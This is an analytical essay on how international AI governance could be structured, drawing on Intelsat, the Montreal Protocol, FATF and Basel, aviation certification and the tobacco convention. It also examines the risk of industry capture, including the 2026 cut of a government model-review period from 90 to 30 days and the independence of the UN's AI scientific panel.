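Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, had two founding agreements. Governments signed the first, which created the organisation. Each government, or a telecommunications body it chose, signed the second, which covered money and operations. The United States chose COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962 for this purpose. Telephone companies and other carriers held half of COMSAT's shares, and the public held the rest. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

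COMSAT also managed the satellite system. Members put in capital and paid for the service, and received a return on their investment and free access to the technical information, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the nonprofit research organisation Forethought. COMSAT hired other companies through competitive contracts to build the technology.

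Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European member had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including those on budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but could not block them permanently if Canada, Australia and Japan voted with the United States. Members took most decisions unanimously.

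The United States and its partners reached these agreements in 1964, two years after Congress passed the law on COMSAT. They moved quickly partly because they kept the group small and postponed the permanent terms. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's role as manager by 1979, a decade after Intelsat achieved global coverage. The Soviet Union stayed outside and founded a much smaller rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

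Forethought suggests Intelsat as a promising model if governments want a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it does not claim that such a project would be a good idea. It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) turned the model into a draft treaty, with a warning that many details were probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invite others, including China, to join on lesser terms. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without its approval, and the project would hire one or more companies,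 such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI.

The draft divides ownership as follows:

| Holder | Share of ownership |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other founding members | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Votes follow ownership, but companies get none, so a developer would have less formal power than COMSAT did. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes. At first sight the United States would need almost all the other founders, since 52% and 15% make 67%. However, the draft doesn't explain what happens to the votes attached to shares that companies buy. If companies bought the whole 23% and those votes simply disappeared, the American share would be

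$\dfrac{52}{100 - 23} \approx 67.5\%$,

which is enough to decide alone. The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty text leaves this out. Negotiators from the other countries would want it back in.

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on ownership. The American government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite, so COMSAT depended on the government. Today's frontier developers look more like AT&T, the telephone company that told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own global satellite system. Washington set up COMSAT partly to prevent an AT&T monopoly. For AI, a government would have to persuade or force several such companies to work within a joint project after they had built the technology.

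Forethought expects governments to become more involved as AI grows more expensive and more important to their militaries. It also thinks AGI would make a deal easier, because even a small share of the benefits would be worth a lot. Both are reasonable guesses, but AI's military value could make the United States less willing to share anything.

Governments could also copy Intelsat's two-part structure without building AI together. In the notification example, State A and State B would sign the treaty, and their developers would sign a technical agreement on how to count operations, store records and make engineers available for questions. COMSAT joined because it expected to earn money from satellites. A developer would need a similar reason to sign, such as easier access to chips or to the other country's market.

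### Advising without deciding

Company experts advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, but the protocol gives them no vote and no second agreement. The parties must review their controls on ozone-destroying chemicals at least every four years, using advice from expert panels. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees study whether substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost. Governments nominate the members, many of whom work for companies that make or use the chemicals. Members serve as individuals and must disclose their interests, and only the parties can decide what to do with their advice.

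The electronics industry shows how this can help. In the 1980s manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a chemical called CFC-113, which many thought would be very hard to replace. Their engineers worked with the panel's solvents committee and found other ways to clean the boards, or to make boards that did not need cleaning. Reports of this kind gave governments more confidence to phase out CFCs faster. In 1990 they agreed that developed countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

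The panel worked less smoothly on methyl bromide, a pesticide. Growers and manufacturers argued for years about whether substitutes worked in particular soils and climates, and governments granted large exemptions.

Altman's proposal at Évian for an international forum on AI included expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and the UN already has a scientific panel on AI. The ozone panels suggest a more practical job for company experts. They could tell governments how long a proper safety test takes, or whether a developer could keep using its chips during a notice period.

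They could also help to keep a computing threshold up to date as algorithms improve. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that officials would need to know how efficient the best methods are. Developers guard those methods closely, but an expert who knows how many operations were used to train several models, and how well each did on the same tests, can estimate the improvement without seeing the algorithms.

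The ozone panels benefited because some chemical companies could make money from the substitutes and so had a reason to say that a ban was practical. This would be hard to reproduce for AI, because nobody sells a substitute for a very large training run. The nearest equivalents are probably companies that make monitoring equipment, evaluators such as METR, and developers that already follow a proposed rule and would like their competitors to have to follow it too. A panel that included several of these groups would be more useful than one made up only of the largest developers, but it still could not inspect a data centre, and its members could withhold their employers' secrets.

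### Standards that officials supervise

In financial regulation, officials from several countries write common standards, ask banks for comments, and leave each country to apply the result through its own law. Banks have no vote, and the standards are not a treaty.

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Assessors check whether a country has the laws that the FATF recommends, and use 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list". The lists have no direct legal force, but banks elsewhere become more careful about doing business with a listed country. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

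Central bank governors from a group of rich countries created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted foreign exchange markets. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee wrote Basel III, a set of rules that require banks to hold more capital against losses. The committee cannot impose these rules, so national regulators have to adopt them. American regulators proposed their version of the last part in July 2023, banks campaigned hard against it, and two years later the regulators had not adopted it.

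The executives' proposal at the G7 lunch in Évian resembles these bodies but was much less detailed. In remarks confirmed by Axios' *New global order* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with other democracies. Altman told the same leaders that OpenAI was an American company and that American law would govern it. If so, the body's standards would bind OpenAI only if the United States made them law.

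OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested an incentive for countries to meet agreed standards, telling reporters that the standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models" (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). A country that met them might therefore keep its access to American AI, much as a country off the FATF's lists keeps easier access to foreign banks. Lehane's remark left open who would guarantee that access. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

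Some supporters of the idea may not have wanted to exclude China. PYMNTS, which relies on CNBC's anonymous source, attributes the exclusion first to Amodei and later to the technology leaders as a group. Quartz (2026) describes Amodei's point about China as a call for coordinated limits on chip exports. Hassabis's published remarks mention democracies but not China. A body for democracies would normally exclude China anyway, but the reports do not show that the executives had agreed on a membership rule.

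In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that the G7 should accept the offer with two changes: government and civil society should help write the standards, and governments should enforce them. He cites the FATF and the Basel Committee as precedents, although he wrongly dates the committee's creation to after the 2008 crisis.

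Wheeler worries that companies would prefer purely technical standards, which would let governments appear to act without changing how companies behave. He would add rules on business conduct, such as requiring companies to give smaller developers access to models and computing power, and would use audits to check compliance. This would address more of the public's concerns but make agreement slower. The FATF began with one subject that nearly every government wanted to address, while governments disagree much more about how to regulate competition among American technology companies.

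Allies also have reason to doubt the United States as the proposed leader, since it had just cut off their access to Anthropic's newest models. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". If a US-led body promised access to countries that met its standards while the Commerce Department could still withdraw that access overnight, other governments would be accepting rules without knowing what they would get in return. The United States could reduce this problem by agreeing to consult its partners and give reasons before cutting off a country that complied.

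China's absence would matter more, because the standards would not bind its developers. China might still join later, as it did with the financial bodies. The FATF started with 16 members and admitted Russia in 2003 and China in 2007, and China joined the Basel Committee in 2009. But those bodies did not begin as coalitions against China, and Beijing would probably find it harder to join one whose founders had also agreed to restrict its supply of chips.

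### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need laws and regulators that met minimum standards, and it would then license and supervise its own developers. The group included two Microsoft employees, who did not necessarily speak for the company.

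Aviation has a close precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines. The United States also does its own assessments, which rate each country's oversight rather than individual airlines. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. The restriction applied to even the safest Mexican airlines, which gave them a good reason to press for a better regulator.

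The AI version would work in these steps:

1. The organisation writes standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. A country passes laws that meet them. In one version it licenses large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks the laws and whether the regulator can enforce them, then certifies the country.
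4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to export advanced chips to them.

A country might have to adopt the trade restrictions in step 4 to be certified. Agreements often fail because each government hopes that another will punish violators. With this requirement, the punishment would already be in national law, and governments would have to act to stop it.

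Small countries with no AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf. Countries with frontier developers would do their own monitoring, so foreign inspectors would not need to see the developers' methods. The organisation could reserve some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Companies could have seats too if governments set up the organisation as a public–private partnership, like the vaccine alliance Gavi.

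Leaving supervision to each country protects company secrets, but the organisation then has to trust governments that may want their own developers to win. State B, for example, would rely on State A's regulator to report honestly about State A's most valuable company. Some secrets might leak anyway, because a good standard can reveal what the best models do and how developers make them. Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the IAEA handles intelligence from its members, letting very few staff see it and penalising leaks. A country could also recommend a standard without giving the full technical reason. They accept that neither method would fully solve the problem, since governments are less likely to adopt a rule without an explanation.

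The trade restrictions would be difficult to apply as well. Customs officers inspecting a machine cannot see whether an engineer designed it with the help of an uncertified model. The plan also assumed in 2023 that the leading countries would soon license AI or do something similar. The United States has not, so it would fail certification under the version that requires licensing. An organisation that refused to certify the country with most of the frontier developers would have trouble persuading other countries to block its products.

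One reply is to start with a smaller club of countries that trust each other and expand it later. Trager and colleagues note that this would be quicker and would ease the problem of secrets, but countries outside it would see its rules as less legitimate. The club could also keep stricter rules for its members while everyone else followed a basic global standard.

### The models side by side

Governments could combine these models. A certification body could take advice from a panel like the Montreal Protocol's, for example, and leave technical standards to a group like the ITU's. The table compares them separately:

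| Model | Who decides | Who must comply | Speed | Access to company evidence | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting membership, as in the ILO | Governments, employers and workers together | States that ratify, then companies under national law | Slow, because ratification follows the vote | Whatever delegates and governments provide | Can join, but may dispute who represents companies |
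| Company signatures, as Bremmer and Suleyman propose | States have the final veto | States and the companies that sign, though a signature's legal effect is unclear | Depends on whose signatures the agreement needs | Regulators would get access to important models | The plan needs both the United States and China |
| Membership without a treaty vote, as in the ITU | States on treaties, states and companies on most technical standards | States under treaties, while standards are voluntary | Months for some standards, years for a treaty | Whatever companies contribute | Already work together in the ITU |
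| Two-part agreement, as in Intelsat | States and the bodies they choose, with weighted votes | States under the treaty, companies under the second agreement | Two years for Intelsat's first agreements | Strong, if the second agreement requires sharing | The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, while the AI draft invites China on lesser terms |
| Technical advice, as in the Montreal Protocol | States, after hearing from experts | States, then companies under national law | Fast advice, with a full review at least every four years | Experts' own knowledge, with no right to inspect | Can join on equal terms |
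| Supervised standards, as in the FATF and Basel | Officials, after consulting companies | Companies, once national regulators adopt the standards | Quick to start, sometimes slow to adopt | Depends on each regulator's powers | China joined both financial bodies later, but may be excluded from the Évian body |
| Certified countries, as Trager and colleagues propose | The organisation's board sets standards, and national regulators apply them | Countries that want certification, then their companies | Depends on countries passing new laws | National regulators see most, the organisation less | Can join, but must trust each other's regulators |

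## Does a seat for companies let them shape the rules for themselves?

A developer with a seat in treaty talks could point out a mistake that would make the treaty useless. It could also use the seat to shape the rules to suit the companies they are meant to govern, which is known as capture. Governments may find it hard to tell which is happening. In spring 2026 the White House cut the time it would get to examine new AI models from 90 days to 30, reportedly after companies complained, and people still disagree about why.

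### The case against a seat

Voters can remove a minister who agrees to a bad treaty, but not a chief executive, who answers to a board and shareholders. The public and companies may also want different things. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for such rules, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

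Weak rules are cheaper for companies to obey, and uniform rules save them from adapting a product to each country. At the Évian summit, Amodei asked governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Tom Wheeler's Brookings article. Wheeler considers splintering a legitimate business concern. But a weak uniform standard could replace stricter national laws, and countries with those laws would lose protection.

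Large companies can gain from strict rules that burden their competitors more. If a safety programme costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the programme, while a competitor with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. An AI treaty would mostly avoid this problem if it applied only to very large training runs, but not if it required every developer to pay for an audit.

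Companies also hold much of the evidence that governments need to judge the companies' proposals, and they can send more experts to a negotiation than many poorer states. Daugirdas quotes the Indian legal scholar B.S. Chimni, who warned that corporate participation could make the UN less useful to developing countries trying to restrain those corporations.

### The case for a seat

Officials who write rules without companies can miss practical problems. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that in May a tech industry source asked whether a developer that gave the US government a model for up to 90 days could also let allied countries test it during that time. Conner was still asking a version of this question in October. Chatham House thinks global governance of AI is a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies.

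Companies lobby whether or not they have a seat, as Bayer points out. If they make their arguments in an open session or a published letter, a competitor or an independent scientist can answer them, while a minister who hears the same arguments over dinner may hear only one side.

### From 90 days to 30

Companies had no formal seat when the White House wrote Executive Order 14409, its voluntary scheme for examining powerful models early. President Trump called off the signing of a first version on 21 May 2026, hours before the ceremony, and signed a revised one on 2 June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive difference between the two versions, which was that a period of 90 days had been cut to 30.

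The cut to 30 days is well documented, but the accounts of why it happened come almost entirely from unnamed people. AI companies and the White House adviser David Sacks had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) cites a report by The Information that companies had asked for 14 days. One source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry had expected more than 30 days. Chatham House wrote that lobbyists had "reportedly" got the order watered down, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

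It is even less clear who persuaded Trump to cancel the first signing. *Silicon override* (2026), a newspaper account that relies on three unnamed people, attributes the decision to calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. Axios also reported that all three spoke to Trump between the evening before and that morning. According to Pigman, Musk and Meta deny this and say that Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after he had decided. One of Axios's sources explained the decision by saying that Trump "just hates regulation", so the callers may have told him what he already thought.

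The companies also disagreed with each other. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary testing in the first version. According to WIRED, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Even companies that supported testing might have wanted a review shorter than three months.

Critics of the companies can point out that the review period shrank by two-thirds, to 30 days, and that Trump, according to WIRED, approved it because he felt it had enough industry support. None of these accounts mentions a better reason, such as officials needing only 30 days for a thorough test. Supporters of a formal role can reply that companies got what they wanted without a seat, and that the public still doesn't know which of them asked for what. In an open consultation, a company that wanted 14 days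 would have had to explain why, and government testers could have responded.

Musk and Zuckerberg could still have phoned the president after an open consultation. So the argument that companies should get a seat because they lobby anyway holds only if officials must also disclose their private contacts with companies.

The dispute also affected diplomacy. A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted to explore a similar framework with China, but that the talks were on hold until the administration settled its policy at home. The administration would probably find it hard to offer another country a 90-day review after rejecting one for its own developers.

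### What a tobacco-style ban would mean

Governments adopted the World Health Organization's (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. Its Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In 2008 the parties agreed on guidelines for doing this:

- Officials should deal with the industry only as far as they need to in order to regulate it, and should do so openly.
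- Governments should reject partnerships with the industry and voluntary codes that it offers in place of law.
- Industry employees should not sit on bodies that set tobacco policy or join national delegations to the convention's meetings.

The guidelines' stated reason is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and companies earn more when people smoke more. The industry also had a record of deception. In 2000 a committee of experts reported to WHO that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine the organisation, partly through seemingly independent institutes that did not disclose their industry funding.

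This reason applies only partly to AI. Most governments want their hospitals and businesses to use AI, and developers share some of the public's interests, such as preventing criminals from stealing a dangerous model. Governments also need more help from AI companies than they needed from cigarette makers. Epidemiologists could study smokers to show that smoking kills, but nobody outside a developer can study an unreleased model unless the developer allows it.

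People who think that any superintelligent AI would be catastrophic, however carefully built, would find the tobacco comparison more convincing. In their view, the product would be deadly even if it worked as intended, and the only useful treaty would be a ban. A company that plans to build such a system would have little to contribute to that treaty beyond evidence about its own work.

Governments that want to regulate AI without banning it could use parts of the tobacco rule. They could keep a company's employees out of decisions where its interests conflict directly with the purpose of regulation, such as how long a developer must wait or how large a fine it should face, and still let them explain how to count computing operations. Governments could also refuse to accept a voluntary pledge, such as the White House Accord, in place of a law.

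A ban on company employees in national delegations works less well when the state owns the industry. China's tobacco monopoly is both a regulator and a company, and its officials have represented China in meetings on the tobacco convention. An AI treaty with such a ban could exclude OpenAI's employees and still admit officials whose main aim was to help their country's developers win.

### States as gatekeepers

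If states are gatekeepers, as Daugirdas argues, they have more control than one would think from the lobbying stories. She describes who makes the decisions, without saying who should make them.

Her example from global health involves a foundation instead of a company. By 2012, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation was giving WHO more money than any member state except the United States, nearly all of it for projects the foundation had chosen. In 2016, after a campaign led by developing countries, WHO's members adopted rules on its dealings with private groups. Under those rules, WHO may still accept money and advice from such groups, but it may not engage with the tobacco or arms industries.

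Daugirdas expects more restrictions of this kind. Developing countries have long worried that private groups gain influence at their expense. Authoritarian governments are wary too, because domestic opponents could use an international body to criticise them. One study she cites found that the best predictor of how open an organisation is to private groups is how democratic its members are.

Authoritarian governments may object less to companies than to campaigners. If the United States and China created an AI body together, they could easily compromise by admitting developers from both countries and excluding the human rights groups and independent scientists who might challenge those developers. That would be worse than a body with no private members, since the companies would have a voice that their critics lacked.

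Excluding a company is also harder when governments depend on it. Daugirdas cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as evidence that Washington will not let a company "make the rules", as Pentagon official Emil Michael put it. Yet an AI treaty organisation that expelled a developer might lose the engineers who explained the developer's training records. The organisation could exclude the developer more safely if national law already required it to supply that evidence. A small state with no frontier developer has even less control, because it has only one vote on whom the organisation admits.

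### How independent is the UN's scientific panel?

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give governments assessments of AI research. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures or specify when a member must stay out of a discussion.

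Oweke, who negotiated for a group of 134 developing countries, describes how governments reached these terms in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but they argued about its independence from governments. Developing countries wanted some say over how the panel worked, and richer countries opposed this. The negotiators could not agree on detailed procedures, so they left the panel to write its own. The United Nations states in its *FAQ* that it neither directs the panel's scientific work nor approves its findings.

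Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, as well as a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank that develops AI. Some governments have complained about the membership for other reasons. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Philippine Daily Inquirer reported.

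Four members out of 40 cannot win a vote, but they could matter more if the panel needs everyone's agreement. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told the General Assembly in June that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center" (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript). She described the resulting report as the minimum level of the panel's concern. She also said that members had felt pressure from governments and from "a heavily industry-funded field", but had "held the line".

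A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University criticised the panel for asking readers to take its independence on trust (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The report names the panel's funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. It includes no declarations of members' interests. It says no member endorses every point, but does not explain how the panel handled disagreements.

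Tucker and colleagues also point out that the report warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They say none of this is "evidence of capture". Their own article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received Omidyar money.

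Their complaint about declarations seems the strongest, because the UN already requires members to make them and could publish them quickly. The panel would find it harder to stop using developers' evidence, since outsiders often cannot test the newest models. It could at least state who produced each figure and whether anyone independent had checked it. In the panel's defence, it wrote this preliminary report in about five months and does not expect to finish its first full one until 2027.

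Company money could become a bigger problem. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. The resolution invites companies to contribute, as long as their contributions are public. It would therefore allow an AI developer to pay for the panel's next retreat, although the panel would be unwise to accept.

### Who pays for unofficial talks?

Brookings, which runs an AI dialogue with Tsinghua University, discloses that Google and Meta are "general, unrestricted donors". The disclosure appears below Wheeler's article on the standards body that the head of Google DeepMind and others proposed at Évian. Wheeler supported the idea, but he called it self-serving and wanted the standards to be enforceable. Someone protecting the donors probably wouldn't have written that, but one article is little evidence either way.

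The donor of an unrestricted gift doesn't choose a project, but the institution still has a reason to avoid offending a donor it hopes will give again. At a dialogue, this might affect whom the organisers invite or which subjects they leave off the agenda, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect. Brookings' disclosure does not show whether money from Google or Meta supports the Tsinghua dialogue.

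Brookings also helps run the Forum for Cooperation on AI. In their July briefing, Tanner and colleagues included a discussion question about what role "private-sector tech giants" should play in shaping governments' frameworks for economic security. Participants in such a discussion have good reason to ask whether any of those companies helped pay for it.

A foundation is usually a safer donor than an AI company, but its money may also come from the technology industry. The Omidyar fund, for example, comes from the fortune of eBay's founder. Without naming participants who need privacy, convenors could publish who paid for each dialogue, how much they paid, and whether any donor saw the guest list beforehand.

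### Safeguards and the failures they address

No single safeguard deals with every way in which a company might gain too much influence:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published submissions and a public log of private meetings | Secret lobbying | Calls that officials do not log |
| Published interests, with rules on when an expert must step aside | Hidden conflicts of interest | Honest bias from a career in the industry |
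| Separate sessions for evidence and decisions | Companies bargaining over a rule when governments asked them only to explain the technology | Evidence that companies withhold |
| Seats for civil society and smaller states | Rules that mainly suit large companies and rich countries | Weak technical support for the new members |
| Funding at arm's length | Donors who can threaten to stop paying | Pressure from governments that contribute |

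Submissions are easy to publish, but the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI received more than most small delegations could read. Negotiators should also have to explain changes to a draft. If they cut the notice period in the imaginary treaty from 30 days to 20, they could publish a short note naming the companies that asked for the change and explaining why they accepted it.

Tucker and colleagues compare three existing systems for disclosing experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes experts' declarations in a searchable database, WHO discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the climate panel's members make confidential declarations to a committee. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing each AI panel member's interests and setting up a committee that can tell members to step aside. Under such a rule, a Microsoft employee could explain what records a cloud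 provider keeps but could not help write the finding on whether cloud providers should report their customers. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* adds that allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the experts are fully competent, which is another reason for having rules.

Bengio defends separating evidence from decisions. He said policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide scientific evidence, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that an expert committee draft the panel's annual report and a separate advisory council review it. The Montreal Protocol's panels similarly advise governments without deciding for them.

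In talks on the notification treaty, company engineers could explain in one session what counts as a single training run, then leave before governments set the threshold. The governments might misunderstand something without the engineers there, but they could send a written question and publish the answer. This would take longer than asking in person but would leave a record.

Smaller states need their own seats even when civil society groups have them. According to Daugirdas, developing countries have complained that some campaign groups, especially those from rich countries, had a stronger voice than they did at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Smaller states also need money for travel and technical staff. The UN resolution encourages companies, among other donors, to pay for developing countries' representatives to attend. An AI developer that paid would be funding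 some of the people who are meant to balance its influence.

Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common fund, so that no donor can earmark its money for particular work. That would have prevented the problem WHO had with the Gates Foundation's earmarked grants. A compulsory fee would go further, because a company could not threaten to withdraw it. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its budget from fees that drug companies must pay. An AI organisation should probably charge each large developer a flat annual fee, because if it charged per training run, it would lose income whenever it persuaded a developer to cancel one.
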